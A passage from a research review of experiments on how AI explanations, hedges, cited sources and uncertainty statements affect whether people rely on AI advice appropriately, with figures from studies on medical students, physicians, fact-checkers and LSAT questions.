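How students used the aid depended heavily on when they saw its verdict. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 students viewed the slides with or without an aid, and those who had one saw its verdict before deciding. Their error rate was 27% on slides where the aid was wrong and 13% where it was right, and overreliance outweighed underreliance whether the aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. In other experiments, students gave their own answers before seeing the aid's verdict. At the end, they could choose whether a small reward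 would depend on their own answers or the aid's. Among those who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81% still chose their own answers. The error rates and the 81% measure different things, but they suggest that the same kind of aid can lead to either overreliance or underreliance.

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, then used the task in three studies of how trust changes. Students initially considered the detector trustworthy. Once they had seen it make errors, they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. Some students had been told that the detector might err because it looks for humanlike shapes, and something like the shading of a tree can take on such a shape. These students trusted the detector more and relied on it more, even when its performance didn't justify it.

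So telling people about a weakness made them less cautious. This is plausibly because students who had the explanation saw a missed soldier or a false alarm as an understandable error, while students without it took the same error as a sign that the machine didn't work. The explanation may also have made the designers seem candid, but the studies don't separate these possibilities.

This directly challenges the assumption behind many disclaimers and lists of known limitations, which is that people will check an AI's answers if it admits it can be wrong. If people react as these students did, the admission can serve to justify the system, and could do the most harm where the system performs worst.

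Some arithmetic shows why the effect can go either way. Suppose the explanation leads people to hand a further share *s* of their decisions to the aid, without any ability to pick the right ones. Their accuracy changes by

s(p − a)

where *p* is the aid's accuracy and *a* is their own. For a person who is right 80% of the time, handing over another 20 decisions in every 100 gains 2 points if the aid is right 90% of the time and loses 4 if it is right 60% of the time. The explanation in the study repaired unjustified distrust of good aids and created unjustified trust in bad ones.

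The objection doesn't apply to every error-focused explanation, however. The students learned a general fact about the detector that was equally true of every slide, so it didn't help them decide which verdicts to doubt. They also had little chance to use it to check a verdict, because the slide disappeared after less than a second. These studies didn't test a message about a specific picture, such as "the shape near the left-hand tree may be a shadow", shown while the picture stays on the screen.

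Warnings given in advance have a poor record as well. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment with 80 students in a basic flight simulator. Half flew with a computer aid, and the researchers told them beforehand that the aid was highly reliable but not infallible and that the ordinary instruments were 100% reliable. Many of them still followed wrong prompts that the instruments contradicted. Everyone with the aid received the warning, so the experiment can't show whether it helped a little. It clearly wasn't enough to prevent these errors, even though students could check the prompts just by looking at another gauge.

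People can also start to ignore warnings about particular cases when many of those warnings have been false. Dzindolet and colleagues' army report discusses this "cry wolf" effect. In one experiment, telling people how trustworthy an alarm was reduced the effect. If an AI attached a doubt to most of its right answers, readers would start to ignore its doubts and miss the few that mattered.

### Writing a counter-reason and reading one

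In most of the psychological experiments, people came up with the reasons against a judgement themselves. An error-focused explanation supplies those reasons, which could plausibly work better or worse than having people produce their own.

People find it hard to produce reasons against their own views. In Koriat and colleagues' second experiment, 11 of the 66 people asked for contradicting reasons wrote only or mostly supporting ones, so the researchers had to drop them from the main analysis. An AI can supply the reasons people fail to find, as well as facts they never had. In the film review example from the previous section, someone who had seen only the praise for the special effects could not discover the reviewer's last line by considering the opposite.

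Reading also removes the feeling of struggle that is supposed to cause the backfire. A reader doesn't know how hard the tenth objection was to write, and for a language model it is about as easy as the second. But a reader can reach the same conclusion from the content. If an AI lists ten feeble objections to its answer, the reader can reasonably suspect that no strong one exists. That inference is sound if the AI searched well, but dangerous if it is bad at finding its own mistakes. The backfire did not occur in students who blamed their difficulty on their own ignorance, and a reader would similarly have to know whether to blame weak objections on the critic.

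Someone who reads a counter-reason may think less than someone who writes one. The writer has to treat their answer as possibly wrong for at least as long as the writing takes, while the reader can skip the paragraph. Lord and colleagues' experiments are some evidence that reading can still help, since materials that made the opposite noticeable reduced bias without an instruction to consider it. The written critiques in the devil's advocacy experiments are also evidence of this.

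Explanations seem to persuade people who read them as well as people who write them. Tešić and Hahn report that giving people an explanation for something consistently raises their confidence in it. A justification of a wrong answer could therefore mislead people, and so could a counter-explanation that argues for a wrong alternative.

Koriat and colleagues' most quoted result applies poorly to AI explanations. Supporting reasons had no effect on their volunteers because the volunteers already had them in mind. An AI's supporting reasons are often new to the reader, so they can have a much larger effect, good or bad.

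## Experiments in which the AI explains why its answer is right

Designers often have an AI justify its advice, hoping that people will notice when the reasons don't make sense. By 2020, many experiments had reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed such experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that in almost all of them the AI alone would have been more accurate than the person and the AI together. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with an AI that scored 87.0% by itself. In such an experiment, an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people defer to the AI more often, even if they spot none of its errors.

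Bansal and colleagues therefore selected questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

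In every condition, people with AI advice were more accurate than people alone or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant improvement over the confidence figure. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled. For example, one beer review combined praise with a negative ending, like the film review described earlier, so someone who saw only the praise highlighted could easily stop before reaching the ending.

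### Medical students and fluent reasons

In most of the later experiments, language models write the explanations, which are fluent and often contain facts the reader doesn't know. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested such explanations on 257 medical students in China. For each of 15 prescribing questions, a student divided 100 points among five possible drugs, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o and then divided the points again. About half of the students also saw GPT-4o's reasons. Accuracy means the share of points on the correct drug. GPT-4o was right about 73% of the time, while the students scored 61.7% on similar questions without help.

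| Average accuracy after the advice | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| Recommendation with explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |
| Effect of the explanation | +6.3 points | −4.9 points |

The AI was right much more often than it was wrong, so the overall effect was positive:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3 points

If both effects stayed the same size, explanations would improve accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 44% of the time, and would help more, on average, as the AI became more accurate. Undirected doubt, by contrast, does more harm with a more accurate AI.

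But the students seem to have gained mainly by following the AI more closely. A student who put all 100 points on GPT-4o's recommendation every time would have scored about 73%. Students who saw explanations averaged about 71%, and those who saw only recommendations averaged about 68%. The explanations brought students' accuracy closer to the AI's, which is useful for someone who knows less than the AI, but they didn't help students catch its mistakes.

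Explanations reduced accuracy mostly among students who had initially favoured the correct drug. When GPT-4o recommended a wrong drug to these students, their accuracy after the advice was 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one. Many of them therefore abandoned a correct answer even without seeing an explanation. Explanations improved accuracy most among students who had initially favoured a wrong drug and received correct advice. Their accuracy was 74.6% without an explanation and 88.4% with one.

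Khanna and colleagues explain these results with a model of persuasion. In the model, a student first updates on the recommendation as a perfect reasoner would, given how often the AI is right. The student then multiplies the odds in favour of the recommended drug by a weight that depends on the explanation:

weight = exp(λq)

Here q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how strongly the student responds to good explanations. If λ is zero, the weight is 1 and the explanation changes nothing.

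Suppose a student gives drug B a 30% chance and the AI then recommends it. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other four drugs, the student should now give B about 82%. An explanation with a weight of 2 raises this to about 90%, whether or not B is correct, because in the model explanations of right and wrong answers seem equally good on average. The explanation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, but the student treats it as evidence.

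It is an assumption that explanations are equally persuasive whether the AI is right or wrong, but it fits the data reasonably well. Explanations moved students towards the recommended drug in both cases. The extra movement was larger when the AI was wrong (7.7 points against 2.3), probably because students often favoured the right drug already and had less room to move towards it. Students also spread their points less widely after reading an explanation, so they became more certain of wrong answers as well as right ones.

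### Adding probabilities to the explanation

Showing how unsure the AI is alongside its reasons is a natural remedy, but in one experiment it made explanations of wrong answers more harmful. Khanna and colleagues gave some students a single drug recommendation and others the AI's top two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% for one and 30% for the other. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points among those who saw a single recommendation. The researchers suggest that probabilities leave readers in doubt and that a convincing explanation then sways them toward the AI's first choice.

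This comparison is weaker than it looks. The 3.1-point loss was not statistically significant, and each figure has a standard error of more than 2 points, so the two losses may not really differ. Students who saw probabilities were also better off in absolute terms when the AI was wrong:

| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Single recommendation | Top two with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 10.4% | 18.2% |
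| With explanation | 7.3% | 11.6% |

Probabilities therefore seem to have given some protection, perhaps because the second drug was sometimes the right one. Adding an explanation removed much of that protection. In an example from the paper, the explanation described the strengths of both drugs before recommending the first. Mentioning an alternative may not help much if the explanation still ends with an argument for the AI's answer.

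Khanna and colleagues propose giving explanations selectively, for instance only when the AI is confident. But the answers above the confidence threshold they considered were right 74.4% of the time, barely more than the 73.4% for all answers. If the AI explained only those answers, nearly as large a share of the explained answers would be wrong. Selective explanation would need a much better signal of the AI's errors.

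### Persuasive wording and extra agreement

If fluent explanations mislead people by being persuasive, plainer ones might do less harm. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 participants, who predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a school student passed a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. Some also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants made 20 predictions and learned after each one whether they had been right.

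Contrary to what Marusich and colleagues expected, more persuasive wording did not make people follow the AI more or become less accurate. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The increase was smaller with somewhat persuasive explanations and tapered off with extremely persuasive ones, which also slowed people down. Perhaps participants found the exaggerated language suspicious. Accuracy did not change significantly with any kind of explanation.

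So toning down the language is unlikely to solve the problem, since an ordinary explanation of why the AI made its prediction was enough to increase reliance. In an exploratory analysis, much of that increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were better at judging when to follow it.

In a similar experiment, explanations did raise accuracy, by about 3 percentage points. For *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. People followed right advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy therefore improved because people agreed more often with an AI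 that was usually right, much as happened with the medical students.

Marusich and colleagues may have found no gain because their experiment was too small. Mishra and colleagues calculated that their own comparison, with 120 people on each side, could reliably detect only differences of at least 3.7 points. Marusich and colleagues had 80 people for each kind of explanation, so they could easily have missed a gain of 3 points. Both experiments are compatible with a small benefit, but neither found evidence that explanations helped people find errors.

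Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the AI's separate assessments of the car's photographs and its specifications. When the two assessments agreed, people followed the overall advice more, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time either way. People can mistake additional support from the same system for independent evidence.

### Sources that readers can open

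An AI can also support its answer by linking to sources, which let the reader check it, including against evidence that the AI's explanation leaves out. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations and sources in a study with 308 participants. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong on half of them. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

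The first two columns of figures below show how often participants answered correctly. The last two combine these figures to estimate how often participants would answer correctly with an AI that is right on 50% or 90% of questions, assuming they would respond to both AIs in the same way.

| What came with the answer | AI right | AI wrong | Overall, AI right on 50% | Overall, AI right on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
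| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people follow the AI's answers more, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources made people follow right answers more and wrong answers less. Error-focused explanations are meant to do the same, but the sources did it without the AI expressing any doubt.

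Adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of their benefit when the AI was wrong, but improved users' accuracy when it was right. On these figures, users are more accurate with both than with sources alone if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. With such an AI, the design that best reduces overreliance is therefore not the one that makes users most accurate.

The absolute rates of overreliance probably don't generalise. The researchers used questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so many participants were already inclined to believe the wrong answer. The sources were also real and mostly accurate. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who ignored the sources. People chose whether to click, so part of this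 difference may come from more careful people clicking more.

### Contradictions inside the explanation

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. For example, Theta wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. Anyone who compared the two numbers could see that the answer was wrong.

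Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions like this, and none of the 12 explanations for right answers did. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally, so those three questions may also have differed from the others in other ways.

The drop is encouraging, but agreement was still close to the 73% measured when wrong answers came without any explanation. The contradictions seem to have removed the explanation's persuasive effect without leading most people to the right answer. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them. The highlighted contradictions would then show users why the answer might be wrong.

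### Physicians and citations that seem to fit

Sources are less useful when they appear to support a wrong answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 physicians answering dermatology questions. Each physician answered 16 questions alone. After each answer, they saw the answer from an AI assistant called CORA, with passages from textbooks and clinical guidelines. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and then made a final choice.

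Physicians' accuracy across 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. This is a large benefit, although the physicians answered every question twice and some of the improvement may have come from the second look. Even with the advice, they were no more accurate than CORA.

Their judgements of the citations were closely related to whether they took the advice:

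| Physician's response | No passage seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer after starting with a wrong one | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The fall from 92% to 35% is based on only 48 decisions and doesn't show that the citations caused physicians to switch. Every physician saw citations, and the researchers didn't assign supportive and unsupportive ones at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer plausible may have judged the passages more generously and been more willing to switch.

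The physicians' judgements did help predict whether CORA was right. Three physicians rated the citations for 192 questions, and Chanda and colleagues used the majority view. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where at least one passage seemed supportive and 65.8% of the others. These percentages imply that 13 of CORA's 24 wrong answers and 25 of its 168 right ones lacked a supportive passage, so this lack was about 3.6 times as likely when CORA was wrong. Because CORA was right on 87.5% of these questions, that ratio would have to exceed 7 before an answer without a supportive passage was more likely to be wrong than right. The lack of a supportive passage was therefore a good reason to check CORA's answer, but not enough to reject it.

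The remaining 11 wrong answers came with at least one passage that most raters found supportive. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. A physician who checks only that the passage is relevant will miss this. They suggest that assistants should indicate whether a source proves the answer or just matches its subject, and say when the search found little evidence.

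### Logic questions on which explanations helped

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest contrary evidence. In the study, 80 university students received ten difficult four-option LSAT questions and ChatGPT-5's answers. The researchers chose questions so that six of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong. Twenty students saw only the answers, and three other groups of 20 saw additional information. In the table, "recovery" means choosing the right option when the AI's answer was wrong.

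| What students saw | Followed right answers | Recovery from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 points over the answer alone. About 16 points came from students following the AI more often when it was right, and 8 from students answering correctly more often when it was wrong. If the explanations had only made students trust the AI more, they would have answered correctly less often when it was wrong. Students with these explanations were also more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%.

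One possible reason is that a reader can check an argument about a short text by comparing it with the text. The highlighted routes also seem to have helped in large mazes because checking was easy. Cohen and colleagues also tested visual puzzles in which students chose the missing panel in a grid of shapes, and explanations did not help. In a study with 27 students, accuracy was 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation, while their confidence rose. In another study with 100 students, the group with written explanations recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's errors. This was the lowest rate of any group with AI help, although the differences between groups could have been due to chance. To check a written explanation, students first had to translate the words back into shapes.

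But the type of task can't be the whole reason, because Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions and found no significant benefit. Cohen and colleagues reused the expert-written explanations from that study, and these were much less helpful than ChatGPT-5's on the same ten questions. The content of the explanations must therefore account for much of the difference.

It may have mattered that the prompt asked ChatGPT-5 to explain *every* option in one or two sentences and say how each related to the argument. The researchers showed its output unedited, so students probably saw a reason for or against each of the four options. This is closer to a two-sided explanation than to a justification of one answer. A student who doubted the AI's choice could use what it had written about the alternatives to find a better one. The explanations in most of the other experiments gave readers little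 help in finding a better answer.

The 24-point gain could also have other causes. ChatGPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4o, which wrote the explanations in several of the other experiments, and its account of an argument may be useful even when it picks the wrong option. Students who saw only the answers also followed just 62.5% of the right ones, which left unusually large room for improvement. The experiment can't separate these causes. It had only 20 students in each group and ten questions, so the gain might not appear in a larger study. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and recovery, so one set is probably a copying error. The result is still a good reason to test option-by-option explanations, with the same model writing both kinds.

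### Comparing the team with the AI alone

Most of these experiments measure whether explanations help more than advice alone. A user or employer may also want to know whether a person working with the AI does better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reported each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

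People with AI help did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In one set of experiments, they compare two tasks on which the AI alone scored 73%. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI when classifying images of birds. They scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI when spotting fake hotel reviews, so the AI did better without them.

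The students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment and the car buyers in Mishra and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern. Both groups did better with explanations but remained less accurate than the AI. The law-test students in Cohen and colleagues' experiment may be an exception. Those who saw the AI's explanations beat the AI, while those who saw only its answers did worse than it did. But no group worked without AI help, so it's unclear how well the students would have done by themselves.

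The AI's explanations made no significant difference across Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments. Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that also found no benefit from adding explanations. One would expect this if explanations mostly strengthen the AI's influence, because the gains when the AI is right would partly cancel the losses when it is wrong.

The average is weaker evidence about any particular kind of explanation, because Vaccaro and colleagues recorded only whether an explanation was present. Highlighted words counted the same as a written argument that compared several options. The results also varied enormously between experiments, all of which appeared before July 2023, earlier than GPT-4o or ChatGPT-5. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence against expecting just any explanation to help, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from explanations that help readers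 compare the AI's answer with the alternatives.

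## Experiments in which the AI says how unsure it is and why

An AI can also state its doubts about an answer. The vaguest way is a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but…", which gives no hint of what might be wrong. The AI can be more specific by naming the evidence, detail or assumption that could make the answer wrong. Specific doubts should help more because they give the reader something to check, but they take longer to read and the AI can get them wrong.

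### Hedging words

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a preregistered experiment with 404 people that tested two kinds of hedge in AI answers to health questions. First-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but…") made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, but also more accurate. According to an exploratory analysis, accuracy rose because people followed fewer wrong answers, although they still followed some. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but…") had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

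So even a vague hedge can do more than lower trust. But by the break-even condition, a hedge that helps when the AI is often wrong could do harm when the AI is rarely wrong.

The exact words matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* used a simulated trivia task to measure how often people relied on answers with different opening phrases. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports these rates, among others:

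| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be noise. The overall pattern is clear, though, and people almost always discarded an answer that began with "I'm not sure". Discarding it can be a mistake if they have no better answer. If an AI's answer to a four-option question has a 50% chance of being right, someone who rejects it and guesses among the other three will be right only about 17% of the time.

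### Wording that matches the model's confidence

A hedge is more useful if the AI attaches it mainly to answers that are likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how much of a model's information about its own reliability reaches the reader. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its internal probabilities but did not show it to participants. Each participant read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

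The researchers measured calibration by sorting the answers into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

calibration error = Σ (n / N) × |average confidence − share right|

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total number of answers. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

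| | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Discrimination, PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

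The 122 people who read the models' default explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities distinguished the two fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. People would probably have overestimated the models less on ordinary questions.

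In a second experiment, 179 other people read answers in nine styles, which combined three levels of certainty (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34. People's confidence in the answers closely followed the stated certainty, but it also rose with the length of the explanation. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as their average score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

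Some of the reasons were poor, which may help to explain this. A model told to give a reason for doubt will give one even when there is none. For example, one question asked what a moving cart and a stationary cart have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When the researchers told it to explain why it was *not* sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A shorter version of the explanation ended by recommending a wrong option.

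The second experiment did not systematically match the wording to the model's confidence, so Steyvers and colleagues simulated this afterwards by keeping only the judgements where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" answers where the model's confidence was at most 65% and "sure" answers where it was above 75%. The last column of the table shows the resulting improvements.

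Those figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, discrimination for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 and calibration error was 0.20, both still better than with default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models reworded their default explanations, gave similar results.

These results suggest that even "I am not sure" can help people tell which answers to doubt, provided the AI uses it selectively. Zhu and colleagues found little benefit from selective hedging, but their raters were language models, which might respond to hedges differently from people.

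Although participants became better at judging the AI's answers, their own answers did not improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Their answers were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. They had learned which answers were doubtful but didn't know enough about the subjects to find better ones. The same hedges would be more useful to someone who could look up the doubtful answers.

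### Explaining the doubt or explaining the verdict

The fact-checking study behind the windmill example compares justifying explanations with uncertainty explanations. Warren and colleagues randomly assigned 208 people to read justifications of the AI's verdicts, explanations of its uncertainty, or only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty percentage. Everyone saw that percentage and could click to open the two evidence documents. The researchers lightly edited the explanations so that both kinds had similar length and structure for each claim.

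For each of eight claims, participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. In pilot sessions, the researchers had asked whether each claim was true or false, but people often just read the evidence and ignored the AI. The final design therefore measures how well people judged when to rely on the AI, which is not quite the same as whether they judged the claims correctly.

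| | Uncertainty explanation | Justifying explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Appropriate decisions | 69.6% | 68.3% | 68.7% |

In the last row, a decision is appropriate if the person used a right verdict or chose more research instead of using a wrong one. The AI was right on half the claims, so each figure in this row is the average of the two success rates. The three groups differ by little more than a point. Warren and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the groups relied on the AI, or in how well they distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one.

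Even if the differences in the table are real, they are mostly a tradeoff rather than a large improvement in judgement. Compared with justifications, uncertainty explanations made people about 7 percentage points less likely to use a wrong verdict and 5 points less likely to use a right one. With an AI that is right on 80 of 100 claims, people would do further research on about 1.5 more wrong verdicts and 3.7 more right ones. That could be worthwhile if the research is quick and publishing a false verdict would do serious harm.

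The experiment's design may also have limited how much the uncertainty explanations could help. Warren and colleagues varied certainty and correctness independently, so high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones. The certainty percentage therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, and the uncertainty explanations gave reasons for a number that didn't help people tell when the AI was wrong. People still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. Explaining a more informative percentage could be more useful, although the experiment with medical students suggests that adding justifications to probabilities can do harm.

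Participants rated both uncertainty explanations and justifications clearly higher than the restated verdict for helping them determine how reliable the system was, but neither led to better decisions about when to rely on the AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings were 3.80 for uncertainty explanations, 3.88 for justifications and 3.32 for the restated verdict. When participants rated how useful the explanations were to the decision, only justifications scored reliably higher than the restatement. The groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the AI or their confidence in their own decisions.

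Some participants reported that the sources of doubt stated in the uncertainty explanations helped them judge when to trust the system less, but one found the AI "very contradictory and confused" on some claims. In the windmill explanation, for example, two fragments of one sentence seem to conflict, which could give that impression.

### What people did with the evidence

Participants relied on the evidence documents more than on anything else, and reported using them in 68% of their decisions. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In the experiment with the fictional AI Theta, most participants never opened a source. Warren and colleagues put the click rate in the experiment on hedges at about 7%, even though its questions were about health.

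The likely reason is convenience, since people here could open short documents next to the AI's verdict, whereas in those experiments they had to follow links to outside pages. The fact-checking task may also have encouraged them to look. The explanations referred to particular passages too, but that can't be the main reason, because people without explanations opened the documents even more often.

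In the group without explanations, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% of those who read uncertainty explanations and 57% of those who read justifications. Both kinds of explanation seem to have led people to read less of the evidence, without making their decisions noticeably worse. The groups may have performed so similarly because people who got no explanation could find the same information in the documents. Uncertainty explanations might make more difference where the evidence is long or hard to get.

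Easy access to evidence also has risks. The researchers left out the names of the sources, and participants guessed how reliable the documents were from their style and use of statistics. Some found a document more credible because it contained numbers, but a misleading source can also include numbers. People who trusted the AI more tended to use the evidence less (correlation −0.29), so those most inclined to follow a wrong verdict may be the least likely to check it.

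### Naming the feature behind the doubt

A good reason for doubt can identify what information is missing. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening model that wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man. Their method put the uncertainty at 0.916 and attributed 0.48 of this to the fact that he smoked. An oncologist pointed out that the record stated whether he smoked but not how much, which one needs to know. The overall figure alone would not have drawn attention to this gap.

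The method tries to reconstruct the patient's data from the model's internal summary of it. Parts that are hard to reconstruct are probably unlike the data the model learned from, and they count for more if they matter to the prediction:

uncertainty = Σ (importance of each part × its reconstruction error)

Each term in the sum is one part's contribution to the uncertainty, so the explanation comes from the same calculation as the score. A language model's stated reason for doubt, by contrast, may not be what made it uncertain.

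Wang and colleagues tested these explanations on five medical experts, who each looked at nine images of blood cells, six of which the model had misclassified. The experts first saw the model's classification and an uncertainty score, and rated how much they agreed. They then saw which parts of the image caused the uncertainty, such as an oddly shaped nucleus, and reported whether this had changed their confidence in the model's classification.

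When the experts saw only the score, they agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. After seeing the explanations, they tended to become more confident when the model was right and less confident when it was wrong and had high uncertainty. The results were mixed when the model was wrong but had low uncertainty. In 4 of those 15 responses, experts became more confident in a wrong classification because the highlighted areas matched their own doubts. The students who trusted a "contrast detector" more after learning why it might err may have reacted similarly, since a system that flags the right sources of uncertainty can seem competent even when its answer is wrong.

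A sample of five experts can show that such reactions occur, but not how common they are. Even if the 30 responses were independent, 12 out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 58%. The real uncertainty is larger because each expert gave six of the responses, so they weren't independent. Each combination of correctness and uncertainty included only three images, so one unusual combination could have changed the result.

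The study also had no comparison group that took a second look without an explanation. The experts reported changes in their confidence but didn't make a new diagnosis, so the study can't show whether the explanations made them more accurate. It is mainly a reason to run a larger experiment that includes confident errors, where the explanations seemed least reliable.

### Using doubts to decide what to check

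*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared specific doubts with simple confidence labels in a task where people could check only part of the AI's work. Eighteen regular users of language models each reviewed two long AI-written texts as if preparing them for a teammate. They could make five checks per text, such as opening a Wikipedia page or asking another model.

For one text, participants saw a label of low, medium or high support on each sentence. For the other, they saw a ranked list of specific doubts, each with an explanation of what might be wrong and a suggestion for how to check it. For example, one doubt might be that the text gives one location in place of another.

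| Average per text | Confidence labels | Specific doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on content without errors, of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Accuracy when judging the checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |

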